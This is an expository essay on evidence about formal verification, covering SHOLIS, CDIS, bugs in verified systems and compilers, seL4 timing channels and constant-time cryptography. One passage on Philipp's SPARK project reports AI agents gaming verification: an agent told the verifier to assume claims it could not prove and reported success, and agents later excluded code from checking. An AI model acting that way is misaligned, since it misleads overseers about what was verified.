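The engineer using VDM asked about 20 more questions, all of them about data and exceptional conditions. That engineer's questions revealed an exception missing from the requirements document. The other engineer never noticed it, and the colleagues who took over the design didn't question it. The conventional team discovered the omission only when its program failed tests that the formal team had written. The late repair raised the program's McCabe complexity, a count of independent paths through the code, from 10 to 74. With the company's normal process alone, the product would have shipped with the error.

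Formalization clearly removed an error in this case. But each side had one engineer, so the difference may be partly due to the individuals.

*Producing More Reliable Software* (Widmaier, Smidts and Huang, 2000) describes a second comparison, in which two companies received the same specification for a badge reader at a building entrance, with equal budgets and schedules. The customer had planted two faults in the specification. A seven-person team at a company with a highly rated conventional process judged it "one of the best seen" and found neither fault. The other company's two computer scientists, who used formal methods, found both during requirements analysis but ran out of time before proving any theorems. They also spent 178 hours on the requirements, compared with 83 for the conventional team, so the extra time could explain part of the result.

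Both programs fell far short of the target, which was for 99% of transactions to run without a critical failure. In independent testing, the formal team's program reached 77% and the other 56%. The formal team had found two errors in the requirements but apparently delivered a program that still suffered from them. Widmaier and colleagues estimate that the program would have reached 98% if the team had documented and removed those errors.

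Formalizing requirements early gives engineers more time to act on what they learn. Lutz later worked with Easterbrook and colleagues on *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, which describes three spacecraft projects in which engineers formalized fault-protection requirements while these were still changing, and passed the results back to the projects. But writing a specification early can't clarify requirements that nobody knows about yet, and *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers on complicated embedded systems go on discovering requirements into deployment and beyond.

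### Formal and informal design in an air-traffic system

CDIS displayed flight and weather information to air-traffic controllers in London. The British company Praxis delivered the system, which had nearly 200,000 lines of C, in 1992 and gave outside researchers access to its fault records. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, used the records to compare modules Praxis had designed using formal methods with those it had designed informally. They examined changes made in the two years after delivery and about 3,000 fault reports made before it, leaving out some 900 reports that were duplicates or described no real problem. Finney reproduces their figures.

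| Measure | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to fix faults before delivery, per 1,000 lines | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults found in unit testing, per module | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes after delivery, per 1,000 lines | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Before delivery, the formal and informal modules needed almost the same number of changes. After delivery, the informal modules needed nearly three times as many as the formal ones, although this comparison rests on only 185 changes. About 97% of all changes to the formal modules came before delivery, compared with 93% for the informal ones. The formal modules may therefore have started with almost as many faults, but fewer were left for the customer to find.

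Praxis used formal design mostly in the critical modules, which it gave to its best developers, and informal design for the user interface, where people notice faults easily. Either choice could by itself produce a gap like the one in the table. CDIS is also weaker evidence about specifications than its fame suggests, because Praxis wrote a formal specification of the system's core functions before splitting up the design work. Pfleeger and Hatton found that the code was unusually simple and loosely connected under both design methods, and thought the formal specification was probably the reason. If so, the informal modules benefited too, and comparing them with the formal ones understates the specification's effect.

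We can't tell from the records how many of the faults began in the specification. Tian (2014), in lecture notes titled *Empirical Software Engineering*, notes that the researchers traced each report to the modules that changed but did little root-cause analysis. Tian calls the study "inconclusive, but some indications", which seems fair.

IBM had earlier made a stronger claim about CICS, its transaction-processing software. In the first eight months after a release, customers reported about 2.5 times fewer problems in code that IBM had specified in the formal language Z than in the rest of the code. Finney is unconvinced because IBM's graph has no scale on its vertical axis and its papers don't make clear which code the comparison covers. If the rest included old code, customers could have reported more problems in it because they had used it for years and had barely begun to use the new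 features specified in Z.

### Faults by stage in a helicopter system

The most detailed record comes from another Praxis project, SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are outside the safe limits for a helicopter to take off or land. King, Hammond and colleagues (2000) report in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* that Praxis turned more than 4,000 English requirements statements into about 300 pages of Z and English. Engineers then wrote proofs about the specification itself, most of which showed that an operation has a defined result in every situation where the system might call on it. Later they proved that the safety-critical code met the specification, and that none of the code could fail with an error such as division by zero.

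The project logged 330 faults, counting only errors in the specification, design or code that could have led to a fault in the delivered system. The percentages below come from UT Austin's *Fault Breakdown*, a lecture slide on the project, and cover the stages meant mainly to find faults. The last column is calculated from these percentages, the 330 faults and the project's 19 person-years of work.

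| Stage | Faults found | Effort | Faults per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 9.3 |
| Unit testing | 15.75% | 25% | 0.9 |
| Integration testing | 1.25% | 1% | 1.8 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.7 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 3.3 |
| Acceptance testing | 1.25% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

An earlier paper on the project, *The Value of Verification*, counted every error that needed correction, even clerical slips, and reported nearly the same percentages.

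Proofs about the specification found many faults for the effort spent on them, but they came first, when there were more faults left to find. That effort also excludes writing the Z, which King and colleagues say Praxis would have done anyway. Including the whole specification stage lowers the yield to about 3.7 faults per person-month, close to that of system testing. The work is still worthwhile, since a fault in a specification usually takes much less effort to fix before anyone has written code from it.

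Two teams had already formally reviewed the specification, which was written in the formal language Z, when the proof work began. The engineers doing the proofs then found 50 more faults in it. Over the same period and with similar effort, the independent test team found four while using the same document to write about 300 pages of test cases. King and colleagues think the engineers did better because doing the proofs forced them to understand the specification more deeply.

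Of the 32 faults sorted by type, eleven were contradictions, such as an operation whose required result broke a rule that the system always had to obey. Seven were missing cases, and four left out the history of what the user had done, so that a button could be available before the user had made the necessary selection. Faults like these tend to block a proof, but the other ten didn't. In six of those, the specification was well defined but asked for the wrong behavior, and in four it left open a value that it should have fixed. The engineers noticed these ten because they were working through the formulas by hand and saw that the meaning wasn't what they expected. An automatic prover could have completed those proofs and reported success. A project that automates its proofs may therefore miss such faults unless someone still studies the specification that closely.

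Proofs about the code found fewer faults, mostly obscure ways for the program to crash. In a more serious case, an engineer trying to prove a safety property found a path through the program that broke one of its assumptions, and a developer then put the real system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

King and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from SHOLIS because it was one commercial project with no comparison group, nobody had analyzed how severe the faults were, and the four engineers who did the proofs had years of experience with formal methods. Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, adds that the figures are old and that formal techniques have improved since.

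System validation testing, which exercised the whole finished system, found about 71 faults, more than any other stage in the table. King and colleagues give no breakdown, but say that these faults often originated in the requirements or in how Praxis had captured them in Z, rather than in code that departed from the Z. Some mistakes about what the software should do therefore went undetected through the writing of a formal specification, two reviews and some 150 proofs.

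## Bugs found in formally verified software

The engineers on SHOLIS found its faults while still building it. Researchers have also searched for bugs in software after its developers had finished the proofs, and have usually found some. The location of these bugs matters more than their number, because it shows which errors the proofs could have caught.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several machines that exchange messages, and it has to keep working when a machine crashes or the network loses, repeats or reorders messages. The protocols that coordinate the machines are hard to implement. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Two, IronFleet and Verdi, run copies of the same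 service on several servers, so that clients seem to be using one reliable machine. The third, Chapar, stores data and is meant to ensure that anyone who can see an effect, such as a reply, can also see its cause.

In each system, unverified code connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues call this code the shim layer. They read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and ran the servers with duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs in all.

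| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang, and some also corrupted results. Verdi, for example, used spaces and newlines to separate commands but did not escape them inside a client's data. If a client asked for a key whose name contained a newline and a second command, the server would execute both commands and send two replies. The client expected one reply per request, so its later requests got the wrong answers. Verdi also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

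Chapar's servers sent updates to each other over UDP, a network protocol that can drop or repeat packets, but the algorithm they implemented assumes a reliable network. A repeated packet could replace a new value with an old one. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that the consistency guarantee holds if communication has the properties described in their model, but UDP doesn't have those properties.

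The bugs in IronFleet's tools were more alarming, because together they made the verification meaningless, even though the verifier's logical core wasn't at fault. The distribution included a 64-bit theorem prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. Dafny then printed its usual summary, showing no errors, followed by a message that the prover had crashed. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading after the summary, so it passed and compiled any program, even one that asserted "false".

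### A seven-line loophole

The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it didn't require servers to ignore requests they had already handled, although IronFleet's code did ignore them. If a client asks the servers to add 1 to a counter and gets no reply, it has to send the request again, because it can't tell whether the request was lost or only the reply. If only the reply was lost, the repeated request could make the servers add 1 twice. To prevent this, servers usually number each client's requests and ignore any number they have already handled.

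Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap by changing seven lines of code so that the servers no longer ignored repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the counter could have any value after a single request to add 1.

IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification didn't guarantee that each request would be handled exactly once, but said they already knew. In their view, linearizability, the property they had set out to prove, doesn't include this guarantee, and the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. If the intended meaning is what the developers had in mind, the specification was faithful, but programmers who build on such a library generally expect it to handle duplicates and would get wrong results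 if it didn't.

This gap never made the original code produce a wrong result, because its programmers knew what clients need and wrote the feature that the specification omitted. A solver given only the specification might well have left it out, just as one solver returned an empty list when asked to sort. A weak specification can therefore go unnoticed for years while people write the code, then cause errors when a machine rewrites it.

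Chapar had a simpler specification bug. A test program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. Instead, it mistakenly checked for the post again after already establishing that the post was there, so the check could never fail.

### Errors removed, moved and left alone

The zeros in the table's first row are good evidence that verification removes errors. For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined 555 confirmed bug reports from one year for four deployed, unverified systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, at least one in each system, even though people had studied such protocols for decades. A protocol bug in the code can survive verification only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it, which probably explains why none were found in the verified systems.

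Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare the total numbers of bugs because the unverified systems were larger, had many more features and had users all over the world who reported problems. Verifying a protocol removes serious errors, but protocol bugs were only 2% of the 555 reported. Storage and management tools accounted for 70%, and none of the three verified systems had much of either.

All 16 bugs in the verified systems, on the other hand, were in places where the proofs offered no protection. Few of them are good examples of verification moving errors, although the claim that it only moves errors is based on them. Most of the shim-layer bugs would probably have existed without any proofs, since programmers who don't use verification also forget to escape newlines and delete backups too early. Verification would have moved errors into the shim layer only if the developers had become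 more careless about it because they trusted the proofs, and the study can't show whether they did.

One bug in Verdi may be a side effect of verification. Verdi generated part of its server from verified code, including a function that collects the log entries a slow server has missed. The function calls itself once per entry. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server that was supplying the missing entries. Recursive functions are convenient to reason about, and a programmer who didn't need to prove the code correct might have written a loop instead. The proof that the function returns the right list was still valid, because it did not cover memory use.

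### CompCert, GCC and LLVM

Compilers allow a fairer comparison because researchers can run the same tests on verified and unverified ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct result (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting code and compared the outputs. A compiler whose code produced a different output from the majority probably had a bug. Over three years they reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

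CompCert, whose developers had proved that its translation preserves the meaning of a program, also failed some of the tests. Six bugs made it silently produce wrong code, all of them in the unverified front end, which prepares the program for the verified stages. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the compiled code evaluated it as false, apparently because CompCert treated −1 as a large unsigned number. An ordinary compiler, a version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux, also got a comparison between signed and unsigned values wrong.

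Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves memory for a function has a 16-bit field for the size, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit, so the proof did not rule out numbers outside this range. When a function needed 44,432 bytes, CompCert produced an instruction that doesn't exist on a real PowerPC. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the unverified program that turns instructions into machine code, would reject numbers that were too large. It did, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

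After these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover conversions between number types, where several of the bugs had been. By early 2011, the development version was the only tested compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time. Yang and colleagues had designed Csmith to look for wrong-code bugs in optimization stages, and they found them in every compiler they tested except CompCert.

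This is probably the best evidence in either study that verification removes errors, because random testing by outsiders found hundreds of bugs in the unverified compilers under nearly the same conditions. The comparison is imperfect because CompCert attempts fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Csmith's programs also omit floating-point numbers, strings, unions and some other features, so the clean result doesn't extend to them.

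### A correct proof and a wrong encoder

AI agents can now write verified software quickly. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had them build a large collection of security programs in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The verifier proved all 49,280 required claims about the code, but some of the programs were still wrong.

FrodoKEM is a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It comes in several sizes, and the larger ones pack more bits of the message into each number. The agent's encoding routine always packed two bits, which is correct only for the smallest size. The routine passed the official test cases for that size, so the mistake appeared only in the test cases for the larger ones.

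Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but nobody had formally specified the encoding. For FrodoKEM, the verifier had proved only that the code would never cause a run-time error, such as an overflow or an access outside an array. A routine that returned all zeros could have the same property. Only a few parts of the collection, such as the AES cipher and some hash functions, had been proved to compute the right result.

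Another error affected SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. The agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving session keys. When Philipp's program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the two could complete the opening exchange because its checks didn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of Philipp's program might have communicated without error, since both would have made the same swap.

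The agents also weakened the verification itself. In an early version of another program, an agent that couldn't prove some claims told the verifier to assume them and then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agents excluded code from verification in many places. Code that handles network connections needs such exclusions, so banning them entirely wasn't practical, and a person had to review each one. A count of proved claims is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows which claims were assumed and which code was left out.

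Philipp estimates that the approach took between a twentieth and a fortieth of the human time that comparable work takes by hand, though this is based on one comparison with a junior developer. Saving that much time lets a project complete many more proofs, but it still needs the official test cases and independent programs that caught the two errors just as much.

### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026, a dispute broke out over libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), which reported the first of a series of bugs in the library, Cryspen had advertised it as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance". *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine,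 a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

Cryspen replied a week after the first post. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) acknowledges several bugs, including one of his own in a fallback routine that his test machines never ran, but writes that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He adds that libcrux is an early release, that its documentation lists what has been proved for each part, and that Cryspen was revising the documentation to state the limits more clearly.

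Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as "CE Labs", rejects the claim about verified code. A later post by Symbolic Software reports three bugs in code that Cryspen's documentation described as verified, as well as a wrong specification for instructions that let Intel processors work on several numbers at once. The verifier accepts such a specification as an axiom, without proof, as it does the contract of an external routine. A false axiom doesn't change the compiled program, which may still be correct, but the proofs that depend on the axiom give no reason to believe that it is.

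Both sides place most of the bugs in the unverified code around the proofs, as Fonseca and colleagues did, but they disagree about what a partly verified library may be called. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains more generally that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Users of a cryptographic library depend on all of it, so calling the whole package verified can mislead them even if every statement about the individual modules is accurate.

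Bhargavan also gives a history of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Users more often found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that support some 135,000 lines generated from verified code. If the unverified part had more bugs in total, it had over 75 times as many per line. Some of that difference comes from the kind of code, since the unverified part handles differences between machines, and many of its bugs appeared on machines the developers hadn't tested. But both parts belong to the same project and have the same users, so the comparison is better than most. The figures come from one of the library's developers.

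### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, written by its model Claude in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs start from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed arbitrary data to part of a library, normally millions of times, to see whether anything breaks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 such tests, that the compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs.

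The theorem applies to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, with a fixed amount of memory and a formal model of Linux. It doesn't cover functions that the tests never call, or the same library compiled for the Intel and Arm processors in most computers. It also requires very little of the output, so an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would pass unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the picture.

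An advantage of this weakness is that the specification is very unlikely to conflict with what people meant, since almost nobody wants a library to crash when it reads a file, whatever the library is for. Unlike with Philipp's SPARK programs, users don't have to trust the compiler, because the proofs are about the compiled program, but they do have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

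During the project, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change a library before it could prove the property, the theorem covers only the changed version, so anyone still running the old one has no guarantee.

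Two other projects from 2026 proved more about smaller programs. In one, AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system kernel, down to its compiled instructions. The kernel has 6,657 lines, and the proof has about 1.6 million. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) explicitly presents this result as one precise theorem, not as a claim that the kernel is free of bugs, and names the processor model and shared-memory assumptions the theorem depends on.

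Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, had agents write proofs about parts of a widely used decompression library, while people kept control of the specifications. The work exposed undefined behavior under the C standard when the decoder receives no input. In 2024, someone inserted a backdoor into the same library through its build process. A proof about the decoder's source code can't rule out such an attack, because the build can add code the proof doesn't cover.

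### Why audits don't give an error rate

These counts can't be meaningfully compared as rates. The three distributed systems had 16 bugs in a total of about 108,000 lines, or 0.15 per thousand lines, while CDIS's formally designed modules needed 0.58 changes per thousand lines after delivery. But much of the code in Verdi and IronFleet is proof, which never runs, and researchers searching for eight months find different bugs from air-traffic controllers using a system for two years.

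The number of bugs found also depends on how long auditors search and how many projects they examine. Symbolic Software had published eight findings about Cryspen's libraries by mid-February 2026 and added three more that month. By March 7, the total had reached sixteen, after the auditors looked at three further projects. The count also depends on which libraries auditors choose. Bold claims about a library attract people who want to refute them, while nobody may ever audit an obscure one.

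A search that finds no bugs may still have missed kinds it was not designed to detect. Csmith's six years of processor time would have found many kinds of compiler error, but none involving floating-point numbers. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in the operating system and other things the proofs depend on.

Two independent audits of the same system would allow a rough estimate of how many bugs both had missed. Suppose one team finds 16 bugs and another finds 12, 8 of which the first team also found. The first team has then found two-thirds of the second team's bugs. If it also found two-thirds of all the bugs, there are 24 in total. The teams found 20 different bugs between them, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because a bug that is hard for one team to find, such as a crash that happens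 only after a server has missed half a million requests, is usually hard for the other as well.

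## Side channels and other behaviour the formal model leaves out

An auditor who looks only for mistakes in the code can miss a side channel, a way information leaks through effects the formal model leaves out, such as timing or power use. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the example of a program that waits 1 second if a secret bit is set and 100 seconds if it isn't, then returns 42. A proof that the program always returns 42 would be correct, but anyone who times the program can learn the bit.

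Whether a program leaks often depends on the processor. The table is based on Reineke's examples.

| What the program does | Where its running time can reveal a secret |
|---|---|
| Waits 1 or 100 seconds, depending on a secret bit | On any processor |
| Multiplies a number by a secret | Where multiplying by zero is faster |
| Reads memory at a secret address, then at an address the attacker chose | Where a cache keeps recently used memory close at hand |
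| Checks that a position is inside an array before reading it | Where the processor guesses the result of the check and reads ahead |

With a cache, the attacker's read is fast if it falls in the same block of memory as the secret address. With 32-byte blocks, an attacker who tries enough addresses can learn all but the last five bits of the secret address.

Proofs about machine code normally rely on the instruction set architecture, the description of what each instruction does to registers and memory. It doesn't specify how long an instruction takes, so a proof based on it can't show whether a processor leaks information through timing.

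### Noninterference and refinement

The standard definition of secrecy is noninterference, which means that changing the secrets never changes what an observer sees. Let *O*(*p*, *s*) be everything the observer sees when a program runs with public data *p* and secret data *s*. The program is noninterfering if, for every *p* and any two secrets *s* and *s′*,

*O*(*p*, *s*) = *O*(*p*, *s′*).

The waiting program returns 42 either way, so it passes if *O* contains only the returned value and fails if *O* also contains the running time. The definition of *O* is therefore part of the trusted base, and a theorem about secrecy means little to someone who doesn't know what *O* includes.

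A program can also leak secrets that its specification protects. Engineers usually verify a large system in steps, from an abstract specification through a more detailed design to the program. Each step is a refinement, meaning that the more concrete version can do only what the more abstract version allows. Refinement preserves many properties. For example, if the specification doesn't allow the system to crash, the program can't crash either.

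Suppose a specification takes a secret bit *s* as input and allows the output to be either 0 or 1, whatever *s* is. A program that outputs *s* is a correct refinement, because both outputs are always allowed, but it reveals the secret even though the specification seems to reveal nothing. A program that always outputs 0 is also a correct refinement, and it reveals nothing.

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) describes the same problem in hardware. An instruction set may let the processor choose the instruction at which it responds to an interrupt, a signal from a device that needs attention. A processor that responds immediately only when a secret bit is set complies with the instruction set but leaks the bit.

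Some tasks, such as pairing up numbers that have no common factor, need a specification that allows several outputs. This is harmless if people care only about getting a correct answer, but it lets a solver hide information in its choice of output.

Lau and colleagues solve the problem by requiring every such choice to be a function of public information. The designer can pick any such function, so "always output 0" passes, but "output *s*" doesn't. Timing leaks are much the same problem on a larger scale, because a specification that doesn't mention time allows every running time, including one that depends on the secret.

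### What seL4's proofs cover

The seL4 kernel, which controls the programs on a computer and keeps them apart, is the best-known example of a strong proof with a known gap. According to its developers' overview of the proofs, the C code behaves exactly as the kernel's specification requires. For some configurations, another proof extends this to the compiled machine code. Security theorems show that a program can't change another's data, interfere with its use of resources or learn its information without authorization. The guarantee about learning information, called confidentiality, holds only between "domains", which are groups of programs that take turns in fixed time slices.

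According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, that the hardware works as modeled, and that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel through which information could flow. "We know this not to be the case," the developers write. The proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not information that leaks through timing.

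The information-flow proof published in 2013 already excluded fine-grained hardware timing. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks on processors that execute instructions before checking whether they should. When such a processor has run instructions it shouldn't have, it cancels them and restores the registers and memory, but traces remain in its caches. Someone who measures how long later memory accesses take may be able to work out what data the cancelled instructions used.

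seL4's theorems were still true, but what they leave out had become far more important, because a program could now leak data that it never uses in any correct execution. Before 2018, a careful programmer could hope to avoid timing leaks by controlling what the program did with its secrets. With Spectre, the array program in the table can leak data from outside the array, even though it checks the position to prevent that access.

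### Adding time to the model

Operating systems have long provided memory protection, which stops one program from reading another's memory. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, argued that operating systems should also stop programs from affecting each other's timing, and built a version of seL4 designed to do so. Without such protection, a program with access to a secret can leak it by either filling a cache or leaving it alone, which the next program can detect by timing its own memory accesses.

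To prevent this, the kernel must either give each program its own share of every hidden part of the processor whose contents affect speed, or reset that part before switching programs. Resetting takes longer when there is more to clear, so the kernel must also wait until a fixed time before running the next program.

This was not fully possible on the processors of the time. Heiser (2018) presented measurements on three Intel and two Arm processors, each of which had at least one channel that the kernel could not close. On Intel's Skylake, the countermeasures reduced the capacity of the main data-cache channel by about 95%, but had no effect on a channel through the history that the processor keeps to predict branches.

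Proving time protection required changes to the theory as well. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges that the original verification of seL4 had "no concept of time". Later work, including *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), builds on the existing information-flow proofs.

One stage of seL4's verification is a refinement proof, which shows that the C code behaves like a more abstract program written in Haskell. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, asks how to prove that if the Haskell program accesses only memory in its own share of the cache, the C program does too. Showing that the two behave alike isn't enough, because two programs can compute the same results while reading different addresses.

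In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) describes the proofs as still in progress and entirely dependent on new hardware guarantees. For example, the kernel needs an instruction that clears everything a processor core has cached. Ge had sometimes used a workaround that loads chosen data into a cache to push out the old contents, but proving that it worked was infeasible without knowing exactly how the manufacturer's caches replace data. An experimental RISC-V processor now has an instruction that clears the core's hidden state and waits until a set time, as well as a shared cache that the kernel can divide into parts and clear separately. Once complete, the theorem will apply to hardware with such features, but not to the Intel and Arm processors Ge tested.

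Sison also describes an omission unrelated to timing. seL4's manual explains in English what each system call, or request to the kernel, does for the program that makes it. The proofs show that the C code matches the abstract specification, but nobody had proved that the specification does everything the manual leads programmers to expect. Researchers who verified a library running on seL4 therefore had to assume contracts for the system calls it used. One of these calls waits for a signal from another program. Its contract has to cover everything that happens in the kernel between the request and the signal, but the existing proofs cover each entry into the kernel separately. The first few of these contracts are now nearly proved. The developers warn in their overview that users may have expectations the proofs don't cover, but they don't mention this one.

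### Constant-time cryptography

Programmers of cryptographic software try to prevent running time from depending on secrets by following three rules. The code must not branch on a secret, use a secret to choose a memory address, or pass a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs. Code that follows these rules is called constant-time, although its running time can still vary with public data, such as the length of a message.

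The rules become a leakage model when *O* is defined as the sequence of branches taken, memory addresses used and inputs to variable-time instructions. A proof then shows that this sequence is the same for any two secrets. Reineke describes a tool, ct-verif, that combines two copies of the program, gives them the same public data and different secrets, and tries to prove that their sequences agree.

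Suppose a program has to select *a* if a secret bit is set and *b* otherwise. An "if" would break the first rule. The usual alternative is to make a mask *m* that consists entirely of ones if the bit is set and entirely of zeros if it isn't, and to compute

(*a* AND *m*) OR (*b* AND NOT *m*).

A programmer can avoid a branch by replacing an "if" with a formula that gives the same answer. But a compiler may recognize that the formula is equivalent to an "if" and produce the branch anyway. The compiled program still computes the right result, so an ordinary proof of the compiler's correctness wouldn't rule this out. In 2024, some versions of the Clang compiler did this to similar code in the reference implementation of Kyber, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers.

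A proof about source code therefore needs either a compiler proven to preserve the constant-time property or a second check on the compiled program. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) names Jasmin as an example of such a compiler. ct-verif analyses an intermediate form of the program, so its proof does not cover the last stages of compilation.

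Hardware can also violate the assumptions behind the rules. Lau and colleagues point out that the HACL* library relies on integer multiplication taking constant time, which it doesn't on some Arm and old Intel processors. Spectre violated a more basic assumption, that a processor follows only the branches the program takes. Anyone could find these assumptions in the leakage models, but traditional instruction sets included no timing guarantees to justify them.

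In 2022, researchers disclosed Hertzbleed, an attack that recovered keys from constant-time code by timing its replies over a network. Processors lower their clock frequency to stay within power and heat limits, and the power they use depends slightly on the data they process. Code can therefore take the same number of clock cycles for every secret but different amounts of real time, because the length of a cycle varies. Leakage models had commonly left out power use on purpose, since measuring it seemed to require equipment near the computer, but nothing in the models showed that this also left out part of timing.

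### Contracts between hardware and software

A leakage contract supplements the instruction set with a list of what each instruction may reveal. Reineke gives the example of a small processor on which division takes 32 cycles, or one if the divisor is 0 or 1. Under a suitable contract, every division may reveal its divisor. Under a more precise one, it may reveal only whether the divisor is 0 or 1.

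The contract divides the proof in two. Programmers show that what their program reveals under the contract doesn't depend on secrets. Hardware designers show that any two runs that look the same under the contract also look the same to an attacker who watches the processor. If both proofs succeed, the program doesn't leak secrets to that attacker on that processor. On Reineke's processor, for example, a program can safely divide a secret by 7 but not 7 by a secret.

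Manufacturers have begun to make limited promises of this kind. Arm and Intel offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they receive, and RISC-V has extensions with a similar guarantee. But these guarantees don't rule out timing differences caused by running ahead of a check, and in October 2026 Reineke still considered turning them into precise contracts an open problem. Commercial designs are also secret and probably too complex for current proof methods, so outside researchers have to test the finished chips. The tool Revizor generates programs and pairs of inputs that should look alike under a contract, runs them, and reports any pair it can tell apart. Such tests have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

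Proofs have so far covered much simpler processors with public designs. In July 2026, Lau and colleagues published one for a four-stage RISC processor that predicts branches and handles interrupts. They began with the usual constant-time contract plus a clause allowing multiplication to reveal whether either input is zero, but couldn't complete the proof. The contract left out that a program can set the address the processor jumps to on an interrupt. If that address depends on a secret, so does the sequence of instructions that follows. Earlier researchers had proved constant-time software secure down to the RISC-V instruction set without noticing the omission, because their proofs didn't include a processor.

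This is an example of a proof removing an error from a specification. If a contract omits something the processor reveals, the hardware proof can't be completed. If it lists something the processor doesn't reveal, programmers may be unable to prove safe programs secure. Lau and colleagues also combined the hardware and software proofs for Salsa20, an encryption program compiled with ordinary tools. They proved that the processor's cycle-by-cycle timing doesn't depend on the key or message when it runs this program. Readers don't have to trust the contract, because the final theorem doesn't mention it, or the compiler, because the analysis starts from the compiled program.

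The reader still has to trust a simplified model of memory and a 200-line program that translates the design into a standard hardware language. Lau and colleagues also explicitly exclude power use and any timing within a clock cycle. Because the theorem covers only the number of cycles, it would still hold on a processor whose changing clock frequency revealed the key.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

A model can also omit non-physical behaviour. When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This handshake confirms that both know the network's password and produces a fresh key for encrypting traffic. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the protocol correct one part at a time.

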